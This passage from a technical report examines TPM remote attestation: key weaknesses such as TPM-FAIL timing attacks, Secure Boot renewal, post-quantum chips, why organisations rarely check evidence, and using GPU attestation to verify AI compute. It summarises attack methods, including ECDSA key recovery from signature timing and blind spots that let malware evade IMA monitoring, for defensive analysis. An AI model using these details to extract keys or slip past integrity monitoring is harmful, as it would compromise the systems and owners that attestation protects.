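Estonia had the same problem with its national identity cards, which used Infineon chips. In November 2017, the government suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards until their holders renewed them. Estonia already had a register of who held which card, but an agency that had never kept a list of its attestation keys would have had to make one first.

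### TPM-FAIL: keys that leaked through timing

Two years later, Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues disclosed TPM-FAIL, a set of attacks on TPMs from Intel and STMicroelectronics. The chips' elliptic-curve keys were sound, but an attacker could recover them by measuring how long the chips took to sign.

In ECDSA, a common elliptic-curve signature scheme, the TPM chooses a new secret number k for every signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. Anyone who learns k can calculate the private key d:

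`d = (s × k − h) / r (mod n)`

Here h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant. The TPMs finished slightly sooner when k began with several zeros. The researchers timed many signatures, picked out the fast ones and used them to calculate d without knowing any k in full.

"TPM-FAIL: TPM meets Timing and Lattice Attacks" describes recovering private elliptic-curve keys from two TPMs by timing their signatures. The attack needed about 1,300 signatures and less than two minutes with Intel's firmware TPM, and fewer than 40,000 signatures with STMicroelectronics' discrete chip. The paper also describes recovering a VPN server's private key across a network by timing 45,000 connection attempts. An elliptic-curve attestation key (AK) has the same weakness if an attacker can request and time enough quotes. The rule that an AK signs only genuine quotes doesn't help, because genuine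 quotes leak the timing too.

The STMicroelectronics chip had a Common Criteria EAL4+ certificate. The evaluation should have covered attacks of this kind, but it missed a leak that outsiders could measure with software on an ordinary computer. Outside researchers also found the ROCA fault in chips that had passed evaluation. Certification is some evidence of quality, but a verifier shouldn't treat a certified TPM's keys as permanently safe. In 2026, Intel's researchers reported a timing leak in code that many TPMs share, which suggests that manufacturers haven't solved the problem.

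Fixes can also conflict with certification, because a certificate covers specific versions of the hardware and firmware. An agency required to use certified products can have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version that has not yet been certified.

### Revoking and retiring keys

When an attacker steals an AK, the CA that certified it can add the certificate to a revocation list. This works only if every verifier checks the list. A CA can instead issue certificates that last a few days, so a stolen key soon becomes useless, but then machines have to renew them often, and an outage at the CA can lock out healthy machines.

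An EK is much harder to replace because it is the hardware's identity. An attacker who stole a TPM manufacturer's signing key could certify any number of nonexistent TPMs. Only owners who had recorded the EK of every machine they bought could reject them.

When a machine is retired, the owner should clear its TPM, revoke the AK's certificate and remove the machine from the verifier's list. Clearing the TPM is not enough by itself because it does not remove the EK.

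### New Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot has its own certificates, and the ones Microsoft issued in 2011 expired in 2026. The certificate used to authorise changes to the lists of trusted and revoked signatures expired in June, as did the one for other companies' boot software, including shim. The certificate for the Windows boot manager expired in October.

PCs kept working after the certificates expired because their firmware generally ignores the expiry date. But a machine without Microsoft's 2023 replacement certificates can't receive some later fixes and revocations for its startup software.

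Installing the replacement certificates changes PCR 7, which covers the Secure Boot keys. Switching to a boot manager signed under one of the new certificates changes PCR 7 again and also changes PCR 4.

BitLocker on many PCs seals its disk key to PCR 7. Windows can prepare for a change it makes itself, but if a manufacturer's firmware update changes the Secure Boot keys unexpectedly, the user may have to enter a 48-digit recovery key. On Linux, an owner who sealed a disk key to PCR 7 must reseal it after such a change. The signing key in the mail gateway that Thomas and colleagues built would need similar attention.

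The renewal also makes tampering harder to spot for a verifier that compares each machine with its own history. Nearly every PC in the fleet changes for a legitimate reason within the same few months, so a change made by an attacker in that period is more likely to go uninvestigated.

### Moving to quantum-resistant keys

The next renewal will be bigger because a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which today's endorsement and attestation keys use. Longer keys would not solve this problem, according to the NSA (2024).

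The replacements are ML-KEM, which establishes secret keys, and ML-DSA, which makes signatures. The Trusted Computing Group announced a version of the TPM 2.0 specification that supports ML-KEM for EKs and ML-DSA for AKs (*New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, 2026).

A quantum computer could forge future quotes, but one built in 2035 won't undo a check made in 2026, because a quote needs to be unforgeable only when the verifier checks it. Protecting encrypted traffic is more urgent because an attacker can record it now and decrypt it later.

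The deadlines are close for US national security systems, which include those that handle classified information. Stern (2026) gives the default timetable:

- From 2027, new purchases must be quantum-resistant.
- By 2030, all equipment on these systems should be capable of it.
- By 2031, the systems themselves should be quantum-resistant.

Some product types have their own timetables, and the NSA allows exceptions. But an agency that buys a laptop in December 2026 and keeps it for five years will still be using it after the 2030 date.

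Sellers have started to advertise "quantum-ready" TPMs. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (August 2026) gives buyers two definitions related to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). A "PQC-ready" TPM meets version 1.07 of the group's profile for PCs. A "PQC-upgradable" TPM doesn't meet it yet, but its owner can upgrade it securely in the field. The upgrade process must itself resist quantum attacks, or an attacker could forge an update and take over the chip.

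In August, the group did not yet certify TPMs against the profile, so buyers had to ask for the manufacturer's evidence. *Quantum-Ready Hardware May Not Be What It Seems* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone, a security executive, who called upgradability "a vendor roadmap promise about the future".

Which installed TPMs an owner can upgrade depends on the model:

- **STMicroelectronics ST33KTPM.** An upgrade looks possible. According to STMicroelectronics' *FIPS 140-3 certified TPM*, firmware updates can add ML-KEM and ML-DSA to existing chips, and a quantum-resistant signature scheme called LMS protects those updates. Owners should check the firmware version first, because wolfSSL's *wolfTPM* explains that versions before 512 don't use LMS for updates.
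- **Infineon SLB 9672.** Owners should plan to replace it. Infineon's *Future-proof security solution* describes quantum-resistant protection for its updates, but a company announcement carried in The Quantum Insider's *Infineon Advances Post-Quantum Security for Robotics Applications* (2026) puts ML-KEM and ML-DSA in the next generation of chips.
- **Firmware TPMs.** AMD and Intel could in principle add the algorithms in an update, but owners need a firm commitment from both the processor's manufacturer and the computer's.
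- **TPM 1.2 chips.** These need replacing, because the new algorithms are only in the TPM 2.0 specification.

Even the upgradable chips may need replacing. According to Protiviti's summary, *NVIDIA Architect Warns We Might Need to Rip and Replace Hardware*, Thorsten Stremlau expects full readiness to require new hardware because of the heavier computation and memory needs. Stremlau is an architect at NVIDIA who helps lead the Trusted Computing Group's marketing work. An ML-DSA signature at the strength required for national security systems takes up 4,627 bytes, against 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. STMicroelectronics has an interest in saying that its existing chips will last, so an agency should budget for replacement until it has an update that has been shown to meet the profile.

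*wolfTPM Adds Post Quantum Support for the SealSQ QVault TPM* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes one of the first TPMs with post-quantum algorithms built into the silicon. Infineon's SLB9678 made and checked ML-DSA signatures in a live demonstration, according to *wolfTPM Now Supports the Infineon SLB9678 with Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Ishikiriyama, 2026). The chip also supports SPDM on its connection to the computer, which could protect that traffic from probes if the computer uses SPDM.

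National security systems need the strongest versions of the post-quantum algorithms, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87. The Trusted Computing Group's profile makes some versions mandatory and others optional, so a PQC-ready label isn't enough to show that a chip suits these systems. Buyers should ask about those two versions by name.

Outside the TPM, Microsoft's 2023 Secure Boot certificates still use RSA, so agencies that have just finished installing them will eventually have to replace them. After a TPM upgrade, the manufacturer has to separately supply a certificate for the new EK, and the owner has to create a new AK and repeat the enrolment, much as after ROCA.

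### The privacy cost of a permanent identity

An EK normally stays the same for the life of the TPM, so two services that both see it can be used to link their records to the same machine, and often to the same person. A platform certificate also reveals the machine's serial number and parts. This is useful inside an agency that owns its machines, but it is a drawback when people attest their own devices to outside services, or when an official's laptop could be recognised abroad.

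The usual remedy is to show the EK only to the CA that runs the credential challenge. The machine can then use a different AK for each service, so the services can't match their records. But the CA can still link every AK to the machine, and everyone has to trust it to keep that information private.

Brickell, Camenisch and Chen removed the need for this trust in *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (2004). An issuer checks the TPM once and gives it a credential tied to a secret, f, that stays inside the TPM. The TPM can later prove that it has a valid credential without showing the credential or f. Even if the issuer and a service pool their records, they can't tell which TPM produced the proof.

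A service may still need to recognise returning machines, so the TPM can calculate a pseudonym:

`pseudonym = H(service name)^f`

H turns the service's name into a number the calculation can use. A machine always gets the same pseudonym at a given service and a different one at every other service, and nobody can feasibly work out f from these pseudonyms.

Anonymity makes theft of f harder to handle. If a stolen f becomes public, verifiers can calculate its pseudonyms and reject them. If the thief keeps it private, no one can trace the false attestations to a particular TPM, although a service that requires pseudonyms may notice one that is used unusually often.

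TPM 2.0 supports the scheme, but organisations have rarely used it. Intel used a variant to attest SGX, its technology for isolating code in the processor, and ended that service in 2025 in favour of ordinary certificates. The TPM version also depends on elliptic curves, and the Trusted Computing Group did not announce a quantum-resistant replacement in March 2026. Owners who want both privacy and quantum resistance will probably have to go back to trusting a CA that knows every machine.

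## Why is so little attestation evidence ever checked?

Once its keys are set up, a TPM can give a verifier a signed list of hashes. Free software can automatically check the signature, the nonce and the log. But someone still has to decide whether the hashes are good, which requires knowing what every machine in the organisation is supposed to be running and revising that knowledge with every update. Few organisations know this in enough detail.

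### Few vendors publish reference values

The best source for a good hash is whoever made the code, ideally published in a signed Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM). One laptop may need several RIMs, because its boot firmware, add-in cards and operating system come from different companies. Each company has to issue a new RIM when its code changes.

In 2024, the NSA found that few vendors gave their customers reference integrity manifests (RIMs). Few provided a software bill of materials (SBOM) either. An SBOM lists the components in a software product and can include their hashes, but these don't always match what a TPM records. Without either, administrators have to judge the measurements themselves. They usually set up a machine they believe to be clean, copy its values and treat them as correct for every similar machine. This works as long as the first machine was clean and the others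 are similar to it.

The NSA wants vendors to calculate and publish RIMs automatically with every product revision, and it advises buyers to ask for them. Researchers have also looked for ways for the verifier to work without a huge central database. *Evolution of Remote Attestation* (Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, 2026) describes a design in which each machine carries manifests signed by its vendors and presents them with its evidence, so the verifier only has to check the vendors' signatures. This removes the database but not the main problem, because vendors still have to sign the manifests.

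The equivalent problem for keys is much smaller. Only a few companies make TPMs, so the open-source verifier Keylime can include a list of acceptable manufacturers' certificates, as *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) describes. Nobody could provide a similar list for all the firmware and software in use.

### An illustration: counting the valid register values

Suppose an agency has 30 models of computer, and each model has four firmware versions in service at once because some offices install updates sooner than others. The firmware also has five settings that affect the measurements, and the agency allows either of two values for each.

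| What the verifier compares | Calculation | Values it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| PCR 0, the firmware code | 30 × 4 | 120 |
| PCRs 0 and 1 together, the code and its settings | 30 × 4 × 2⁵ | 3,840 |
| Separate log entries for the code and the settings | (30 × 4) + (5 × 2) | 130 |

A verifier that compares only final register values needs a list of 3,840 valid pairs, and a sixth setting would double that number. If it reads the event log instead, it can check each setting separately and needs only 130 reference values, because the numbers of choices are added rather than multiplied. That total is optimistic because it assumes one log entry for each firmware version and that every model records its settings in the same way.

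The list also goes out of date. If each manufacturer releases new firmware four times a year, the agency has to add 120 firmware hashes a year, or about one every three days. It has to add each hash before the first machine installs the update, or that machine will fail its check. The manufacturers could supply the firmware hashes, but the agency would still have to decide which settings to allow.

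The example covers only firmware. Bootloaders, kernels and device drivers add their own versions, and the number of files that Linux's IMA can measure is far larger.

### The missing product

Reference values were one of several missing pieces. The NSA explained that, to monitor machines continuously, an organisation needs a system that gives each machine an identity, collects its quotes, compares them with RIMs and SBOMs, and signals to the network in real time whether to admit the machine. In 2024, various products could do parts of this, such as auditing PCRs or creating TPM identities, but none did all of it.

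The NSA's own Host Integrity at Runtime and Startup (HIRS), the tool that NIST's demonstration used to check new machines, came closest. HIRS, which the NSA called a proof of concept, could combine a machine's identity, quotes and measurements into a report for a remote appraiser, and alert the owner when the firmware or hardware had changed. But it couldn't load reference values from RIMs automatically or determine automatically whether to let a machine onto the network.

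Even with a finished verifier, an organisation would have needed a network that could act on the results, which was a big project if it only wanted to know whether its laptops were healthy. The NSA expected that many organisations would have to divide their networks into zones for trusted machines, untrusted machines and machines awaiting repair. They would then need a way to move each machine to the right zone and send the failed ones a new operating system or an update.

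Some components have improved since then. Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 includes a signed sample policy that specifies what IMA should measure for Keylime, according to Red Hat's *Enabling remote attestation with IMA measurement*. Keylime has a single tool for creating both boot policies and lists of approved files. SUSE (2025) publishes a guide to running Keylime on Linux Micro. However, Linux Micro doesn't use the TPM by default, so measured boot doesn't happen until an administrator turns it on.

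These are useful parts, but they don't make up the combined system that the NSA described. In the talk *Toward Usable Open Source Remote Attestation for Cloud and Edge* (2025), Red Hat engineers Sturmann and Peters said that attestation still needed accessible ways to write policies, clear ways to understand the results and methods for handling updates. Those tasks are most of what an administrator would do with a verifier after installing it. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), which includes a matrix for turning evidence into decisions, was still a draft for public review in July 2026.

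Wegscheider and colleagues reviewed 110 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and concluded that the adoption of hardware-based attestation in zero-trust systems "remains limited". They found gaps in organisations with mixed equipment, in those that let employees use their own devices, and in the links between attestation and the systems that manage logins. Their conclusion agrees with what the Red Hat engineers reported, but a review of research papers screened by one person is weaker evidence than a survey of what organisations run.

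### Keylime and the trouble with updates

Keylime is the best-documented attempt to handle the whole attestation process on Linux. It began at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and is now a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for open-source cloud software. An agent program on each machine collects that machine's evidence. A registrar confirms that the machine's attestation key belongs to a real TPM, and a verifier repeatedly requests quotes and checks them.

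The operator has to give the verifier a list of approved file hashes. If IMA reports a file that isn't on the list, Keylime puts the machine into a failed state. Keylime's *Run-time Integrity Monitoring* supplies a script for making a basic list, but it calls the script only a guide and encourages users to "be creative" in finding their own way to build and maintain one. A later version, *Runtime Integrity Monitoring*, advises making the list on a computer with no network connection, so that an attacker can't add to it. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to follow if the list changes every week.

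Checking attestation evidence is fast. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes a test in which Keylime monitored every program a server ran and every file its root user read. When the researchers ran a script that wasn't on the approved list, Keylime detected it in under a second, and after about three seconds the other servers had cut off their encrypted connections to the machine.

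The script in that test only stood in for an attack. The verifier reacted because the hash wasn't on its list, and it would have reacted the same way to a security patch that nobody had added. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) calls the lack of support for updates one of the major obstacles to using these technologies in production. Security patches come often and may install automatically, and the monitoring system then reports the changed files as violations. An organisation that follows standard security advice and patches promptly therefore gets more false alarms than one that patches slowly.

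Ruffin, Wang and colleagues at the University of Illinois and IBM presented a case study of Keylime, *Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, at a 2025 conference on dependable systems. According to the summary in *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation, and the team also found five weaknesses that let an attacker avoid detection by IMA.

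Wang, an Illinois researcher who was testing Keylime in a simulated deployment, described two kinds of blind spot to Linux developers in February 2025. IMA generally records a file the first time the machine uses it and may not record it again until the next reboot. If the file's location or role changes before then, the verifier may not detect it. The other blind spot involves scripts, for which IMA may measure only the interpreter. Linux has since added a way for interpreters to check a script with the kernel before running it, but each interpreter's developers have to add support for it.

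Many directories on a working server change for routine reasons, which can cause false alarms. An administrator who is tired of these alarms can tell Keylime to ignore certain directories, but an attacker can then add files there without raising an alarm.

The case study's remedy was to generate policies dynamically instead of relying on a fixed list. According to Sasaki and colleagues, this mitigated both the false alarms and the evasion weaknesses, although verification still depended on continuous online monitoring. That is a fairly modest claim, and the tests took place in a simulated deployment. In a real one, whoever controls the system that generates the policy can also approve malicious software, so that system needs as much protection as the verifier.

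*A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* instead adds digital signatures to software packages, covering the files that an update changes, so the verifier can accept a new file because it trusts the signer. The method made 99.76% of the packages in two repositories of Alpine, a small Linux distribution, safe to install without false alarms. The rest, about one package in 400, have to be handled by other means. The method also doesn't help with firmware, and an old file with a known vulnerability still has a valid signature, as with Secure Boot's old bootloaders.

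Storing evidence is also useful. With what Red Hat calls "durable attestation", an organisation can replay past evidence for an audit or to see what the verdict would have been under different rules. An administrator could presumably test a new policy on last month's evidence and count the false alarms before using it on live machines.

The verifier is also software that somebody has to maintain. In 2023, an IBM engineer reported that when the signature on a machine's quote was invalid, Keylime's verifier only logged an error and didn't flag the machine as untrusted, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2023-3674 (GCVE-0-2023-3674)* (2023), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Luxembourg's incident response centre. Red Hat rated the flaw low severity, but checking the signature is one of a verifier's basic duties, and an operator who looked only at the verdicts would not have noticed the failure.

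Security policies can also prevent checking. In Keylime's original design, the verifier contacts the machines, so each one has to run a small web server and keep a network port open. Many corporate security teams won't allow that on every computer. Keylime's developers have been working on a version in which the machines contact the verifier instead.

### An illustration: a hundred alarms a day

Suppose an organisation checks 100,000 healthy machines once a day, and 0.1% of them fail the check. That produces 100 false alarms a day.

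Suppose an attacker compromises one machine and the verifier catches it. The staff see 100 false alarms that day along with the real one. If each of the 101 alarms takes half an hour to investigate, they take about 50 hours in total, which is a full day's work for more than six people. If this is the only compromise all year, the staff will deal with 36,500 false alarms to find it.

| Share of healthy machines that fail each day | False alarms a day | Chance that an alarm is real on the day of the compromise |
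|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 1 in 2 |

The organisation would have to cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of a hundred to make an alarm on that day as likely to be real as false. This assumes that the verifier never misses an attack. If it missed some, the rate would have to fall further.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because real false alarms tend to come in groups. If 90 of the 100 machines report the same new hash the morning after a browser update, an analyst can clear those 90 together and examine the other ten more closely. A change that appears on only one machine deserves the most attention, because a targeted attack would often look like that. Grouping doesn't help if the attacker has put malicious code into the update itself, since the bad hash then appears on thousands of machines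 at once and looks like routine maintenance.

Investigating alarms takes time, but acting on them automatically may be more disruptive. If the verifier blocks every machine that fails attestation, 100 people a day can't work. I expect most managers would have the blocking turned off within a week.

### Where somebody does check

Attestation is in regular use in a few places, and they have some things in common.

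Microsoft's Device Health Attestation, the service that Google's researchers fooled with a Surface Pro 3, issues health certificates that contain only a few answers about each machine. A company that relies on them doesn't have to know any firmware hashes. Microsoft can offer this because it makes Windows and runs the verifier, so it knows what a Windows boot log should contain. But the certificates contain much less information than the log. A certificate can correctly show that Secure Boot was on even if the machine's firmware has been altered.

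Cloud operators have an easier job with their own servers because they buy large numbers of identical machines, choose the software and control the update schedule. The same system that releases an update can therefore add its hashes to the approved list. Keylime's *Additional Reading* lists a July 2021 MIT announcement that Keylime had gone into IBM's cloud, and a defence trade magazine article, AFCEA's *Keylime Provides Root-of-Trust at Scale*, reported that its developers were seeing wider deployment. Both accounts rely on people who built or adopted the software, and neither measures how well it works. IBM clearly did not find the problem solved, since Gheorghe Almasi, who co-wrote a 2021 post about its Keylime deployment, is also an author of the 2025 case study that found the false alarms.

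An operator of this kind can also easily refuse a bad machine. In many data centres, servers need a certificate to connect to one another. Wisehart (2026), in *Remote Attestation*, a post for engineers who run such fleets, explains that the operator can withhold certificates from a server that hasn't passed attestation. The other servers then won't connect to it. The operator doesn't need the special network zones that the NSA described. The rejected server's work moves to another server, so a false alarm uses some spare capacity.

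PC games are a newer use of attestation. In October 2026, Epic Games announced a Linux version of Easy Anti-Cheat, its software for catching cheats, that will require TPM attestation. Garrett (2026), in *Epic's EAC2 v2 seems fairly easily bypassable*, explains that the server will check that the quote came from a real TPM, that Secure Boot was on and that the machine used the right signing keys. As with Microsoft's service, Epic doesn't need to know the firmware hash of every gaming PC, because the server checks only these few properties.

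Garrett, a security developer who has worked on Linux firmware for many years, doubts that the scheme will stop a determined cheat. Attestation on PCs works poorly when the verifier can't link a TPM to a specific machine, and Garrett says this is the case "basically everywhere except enterprises". Players own their machines and have every reason to deceive the verifier, and Garrett estimates the hardware needed to do so would cost about $20. But a game company that catches a cheat by other means can ban that TPM, and the cheat then has to buy another one. Garrett thinks this may be enough in practice.

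The TPM also can't detect most cheating in games. *TPM-Attest* (2026) proposes a similar system and compares it with commercial anti-cheat software that runs inside the kernel. That software inspects the computer's memory while the game runs, which neither TPM-Attest nor Keylime does. A player whose machine booted properly could therefore still alter the running game. The advantage for players is that attestation doesn't give the game company such deep access to their computers.

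These cases mostly fit the explanation that attestation works where one party controls the software or can refuse service with little harm to itself, but a third condition also seems to matter.

| Setting | Does the verifier's side control the software? | What does a wrong refusal cost? | Can the verifier link the TPM to the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud operator's own servers | Mostly | Some spare capacity | Yes, from its own inventory |
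| Company laptops using Microsoft's service | Partly; Microsoft controls Windows but not most firmware | An employee loses access for a while | Yes, if the company recorded it |
| Online PC games | No | A customer can't play | No |
| A defence department's mixed fleet | Partly | A lost morning, or possibly a failed mission | Yes, if it recorded the keys |

Cloud operators meet all three conditions and have the strongest form of attestation. Game companies meet only the second, which was enough to make attestation worth adopting but, if Garrett is right, not enough to make the evidence reliable. The use of attestation does not show that its evidence is reliable.

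This explanation is harder to apply to the Defense Department, which in principle has more control over its computers than most companies do. It tells its organisations in detail how to configure them, and it could record which TPM is in which machine. But it doesn't control the firmware and updates of dozens of vendors, and it has no easy way to refuse a machine that somebody needs.

The organisations that succeed have also reduced what they need to check. Microsoft and Epic check a few settings and signing keys, while cloud operators limit the number of different machines they use. None of them tries to verify every hash on every kind of computer, as a large government department would need to do for the full benefit.

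### Other explanations for low use

Attestation usually adds little computing time, so delay probably doesn't explain why so little of the evidence is checked. Attestation barely slowed the mail gateway that Thomas and colleagues built. *TPM-Attest* reports about 15 seconds for a machine's first attestation and under three seconds for later ones. Sasaki and colleagues found a larger effect when they made attestation part of setting up a secure connection. The median connection took 1,301 milliseconds instead of 2.8, or about 470 times as long. That would be too slow for a busy website that did it for every visitor, but acceptable for a laptop's morning login.

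Even Wisehart, who is enthusiastic about attestation, calls measuring every step of the boot on every machine "a tremendous undertaking", because it affects how an organisation builds and distributes its firmware and kernels. Wisehart sees a benefit in this, since it also gives the organisation a reason to clear out old software and look into where the rest came from. A cloud company with its own firmware engineers can spread the work over a million similar servers. A ministry with 3,000 computers from six manufacturers has nearly as many kinds of machine as the cloud company and far fewer people to do the work.

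The NSA cited availability as its reason for leaving many uses optional. That explains why an organisation wouldn't let a verifier block its machines, but not why so few organisations look at the evidence at all. Keylime, for example, can use a verdict just to send an alert, or to decide whether to release a key or let a program authenticate. An organisation that chose only alerts wouldn't risk any machine's availability, but someone would still have to read the alerts, so labour remains an obstacle.

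A third possibility is that few people wanted the evidence. Organisations could comply with the department's 2014 rule simply by buying TPMs. Boot attestation is also designed to detect a fairly rare kind of attack. An intruder who steals a password or tricks someone into running a program usually doesn't need to change the firmware, so the victim's boot measurements will still be correct. A security manager with money for one new system could reasonably spend it on something else.

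Much of that money went to endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that watches a running computer for suspicious behaviour and reports to a central console. EDR works on almost any machine and needs no list of approved hashes. It can also catch attacks that begin after startup, which Wisehart says is EDR's job and not attestation's. EDR's weakness is the lying endpoint problem, which Wegscheider and colleagues also see in most of the device health checks companies now use.

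Attestation and EDR can work together. A quote can show that the EDR software was installed and started properly, and the NSA lists several EDR products that read boot measurements. Some organisations may therefore be monitoring this evidence without having set up a verifier of their own. The value of that monitoring depends on the product. If it reads the registers through software on the same machine and never requests a quote, an attacker who controls the machine can change the measurements it receives.

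The labour of maintaining reference values seems to me the strongest of these explanations, followed closely by weak demand. Labour explains why attestation took hold first among operators with uniform machines, and why Microsoft's service avoids firmware hashes. But it can't be the whole explanation, because game companies are adopting attestation even though their players use extremely varied computers and the companies can't tell whose TPM is responding. They are adopting it because cheating drives customers away. Defence organisations have been better placed to get reliable evidence, but until now they have been under less pressure to collect it.

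Better RIMs would help distinguish between the two explanations. If manufacturers published complete reference values with every update and most organisations still didn't check their machines, weak demand would be the better explanation.

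## What would AI compute verification ask attestation to prove?

AI compute verification means checking claims about AI chips and what people use them for. ("Compute" means processing power.) An export-control agency may want to know whether chips it approved for Malaysia are still there. A regulator may want to confirm how much computing went into a new model, and governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to check on each other. The demand for evidence seems stronger here than it was for office PCs, but it comes from outsiders rather than the machines' owners.

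*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware. Compute appeals to regulators partly because training AI models on a large scale takes a lot of equipment and power. But Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

### From a genuine chip to a limited training run

The claims that a verifier might want to check differ greatly in difficulty. This table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

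| Claim | What the hardware could sign | What the verifier would also need |
|---|---|---|
| This is a genuine chip | A reply to a fresh challenge, using a key the manufacturer has certified | The manufacturer's certificates and a list of revoked keys |
| It runs approved firmware | Hashes of its firmware | Reference values, and a decision about which versions to accept |
| It is in this region | Quick replies to servers in known places | Trusted servers, and confidence that the key is still inside the chip |
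| It ran this program | Hashes of the software loaded on the processor and the GPU | Hashes of the data and settings, and an understanding of the program |
| This training run stayed below a limit | A count of the operations on each chip | A complete list of chips, a way to add up their work, and a rule for what counts as one run |

A TPM already supports claims much like the first two for an ordinary computer. Location is harder because it is a fact about the chip's surroundings, which a hash of its software does not capture. The last two claims are about how someone used the chip, which a TPM's boot measurements were never designed to show.

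### A hash doesn't reveal the purpose of a computation

A hash can identify a program without showing what somebody is using it for. The same training software, with the same hash, can produce a weather model or a chatbot, depending on the data and settings. Changing one number in a settings file can make a training run a thousand times longer.

The verifier could also ask for hashes of the data and settings. But a hash only shows whether a dataset is identical to one that somebody has already examined. If the developer won't let anyone look at the dataset, the verifier can't tell from its hash whether it contains protein sequences or instructions for breaking into computers.

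The evidence is more useful when both sides agree on the program beforehand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests this for safety tests. Two governments could approve a testing program, run it on a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), and get a result without showing each other the model or the test questions. Because both sides have read the code, they know what the program with that hash does. They would still have to establish that the tested model is the one the developer uses.

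Reading the code is much harder for a full training system, which changes often and which the developer may want to keep secret.

### What a TEE adds

A TEE isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and from whoever operates it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a version for AI. On a server with Intel's TDX technology, the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys the host operating system never has. The processor can also detect tampering with that memory, and it signs a measurement of the software the virtual machine loaded at launch.

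NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends this protection to the GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work. It encrypts the traffic between the processor and the GPU, and between GPUs in the same server. A verifier checks one report from the processor and another from the GPU.

A verifier relying on a TPM has to trust the host's firmware and kernel, while a TEE is designed to keep them out of the protected area. However, a TEE's signed measurement, like a TPM's boot record, describes the software at launch, so it won't reveal a later takeover.

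Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Finished models lost about 1–3% of their speed when the software was well configured, but 30–40% with unsuitable settings. Training slowed by 10–13%, entirely because of encrypting the traffic between GPUs.

These results overtake part of Ansari's assessment from April 2026, which said that confidential computing on GPUs didn't yet support work spread over several of them. It now does within one server. The largest training runs use thousands of GPUs in many servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. They also took the security of the system as given. (The next section examines physical attacks on TEEs.)

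### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

*EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI, describes the attestation procedure for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. The verifier can be the customer's own software or the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which NVIDIA runs in the cloud. This table shows the procedure with NRAS as the verifier.

| Step | What happens | Compared with a TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | NVIDIA fuses a device identity key into the GPU at the factory | Different: this key can sign, while a TPM's EK can't |
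| Startup | The GPU checks the signatures on its firmware and measures it | Different: a TPM depends on the computer's firmware to send it measurements |
| Attestation key | The GPU derives an AK during startup and signs the public half with its identity key | Different: a TPM's AK usually needs a credential challenge |
| Request | The verifier sends a nonce | Same |
| Evidence | The GPU signs the nonce and its measurements with the AK | Partly different: the report gives each measurement separately, so the verifier has no log to replay |
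| Certificates | The verifier follows the signatures back to NVIDIA and checks for revoked certificates | Same, but with only one manufacturer to deal with |
| Reference values | The verifier compares each measurement with a known-good value | Same method, but NVIDIA publishes the values and few PC vendors do |
| Verdict | NRAS returns a signed result that a relying party can check | Same roles, but the manufacturer runs the verifier |

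This arrangement removes much of the work that discouraged organisations from checking TPM evidence. NVIDIA creates a reference manifest each time it builds the GPU's firmware. An IETF wiki page shows how anyone can download manifests for NVIDIA's GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches. A fleet of identical GPUs also needs few reference values.

Attestation of NVIDIA GPUs relies heavily on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and often issues the verdict. A customer can choose another verifier, such as Intel's Trust Authority, but the GPU's keys and reference values still come from NVIDIA. This arrangement may suit a US export agency, but a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust it. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, which a government might not want an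 American company to have.

Outsiders can't easily check the design either. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the system, found that its proprietary design and lack of public specifications hindered thorough examination. The researchers had to work out parts of it by watching the software run. On NVIDIA's own forum, a developer who had listed the attestation steps still had to ask *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

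The GPU's report covers its firmware and driver, not the customer's program. To show which program ran, the verifier also needs the processor's report on the virtual machine and evidence linking the two reports.

### Checking location with the speed of light

GPU attestation doesn't show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. The main proposal for adding this is to time the chip's replies. A server in a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

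`distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2`

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip that sent it is within 300 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A chip's owner can delay its replies to make it seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Network congestion and indirect cable routes also slow replies, so a slow reply doesn't prove smuggling. Each extra millisecond the chip takes to sign adds 150 km to its possible distance from the server. An honest owner needs a server reasonably nearby to prove where the chip is.

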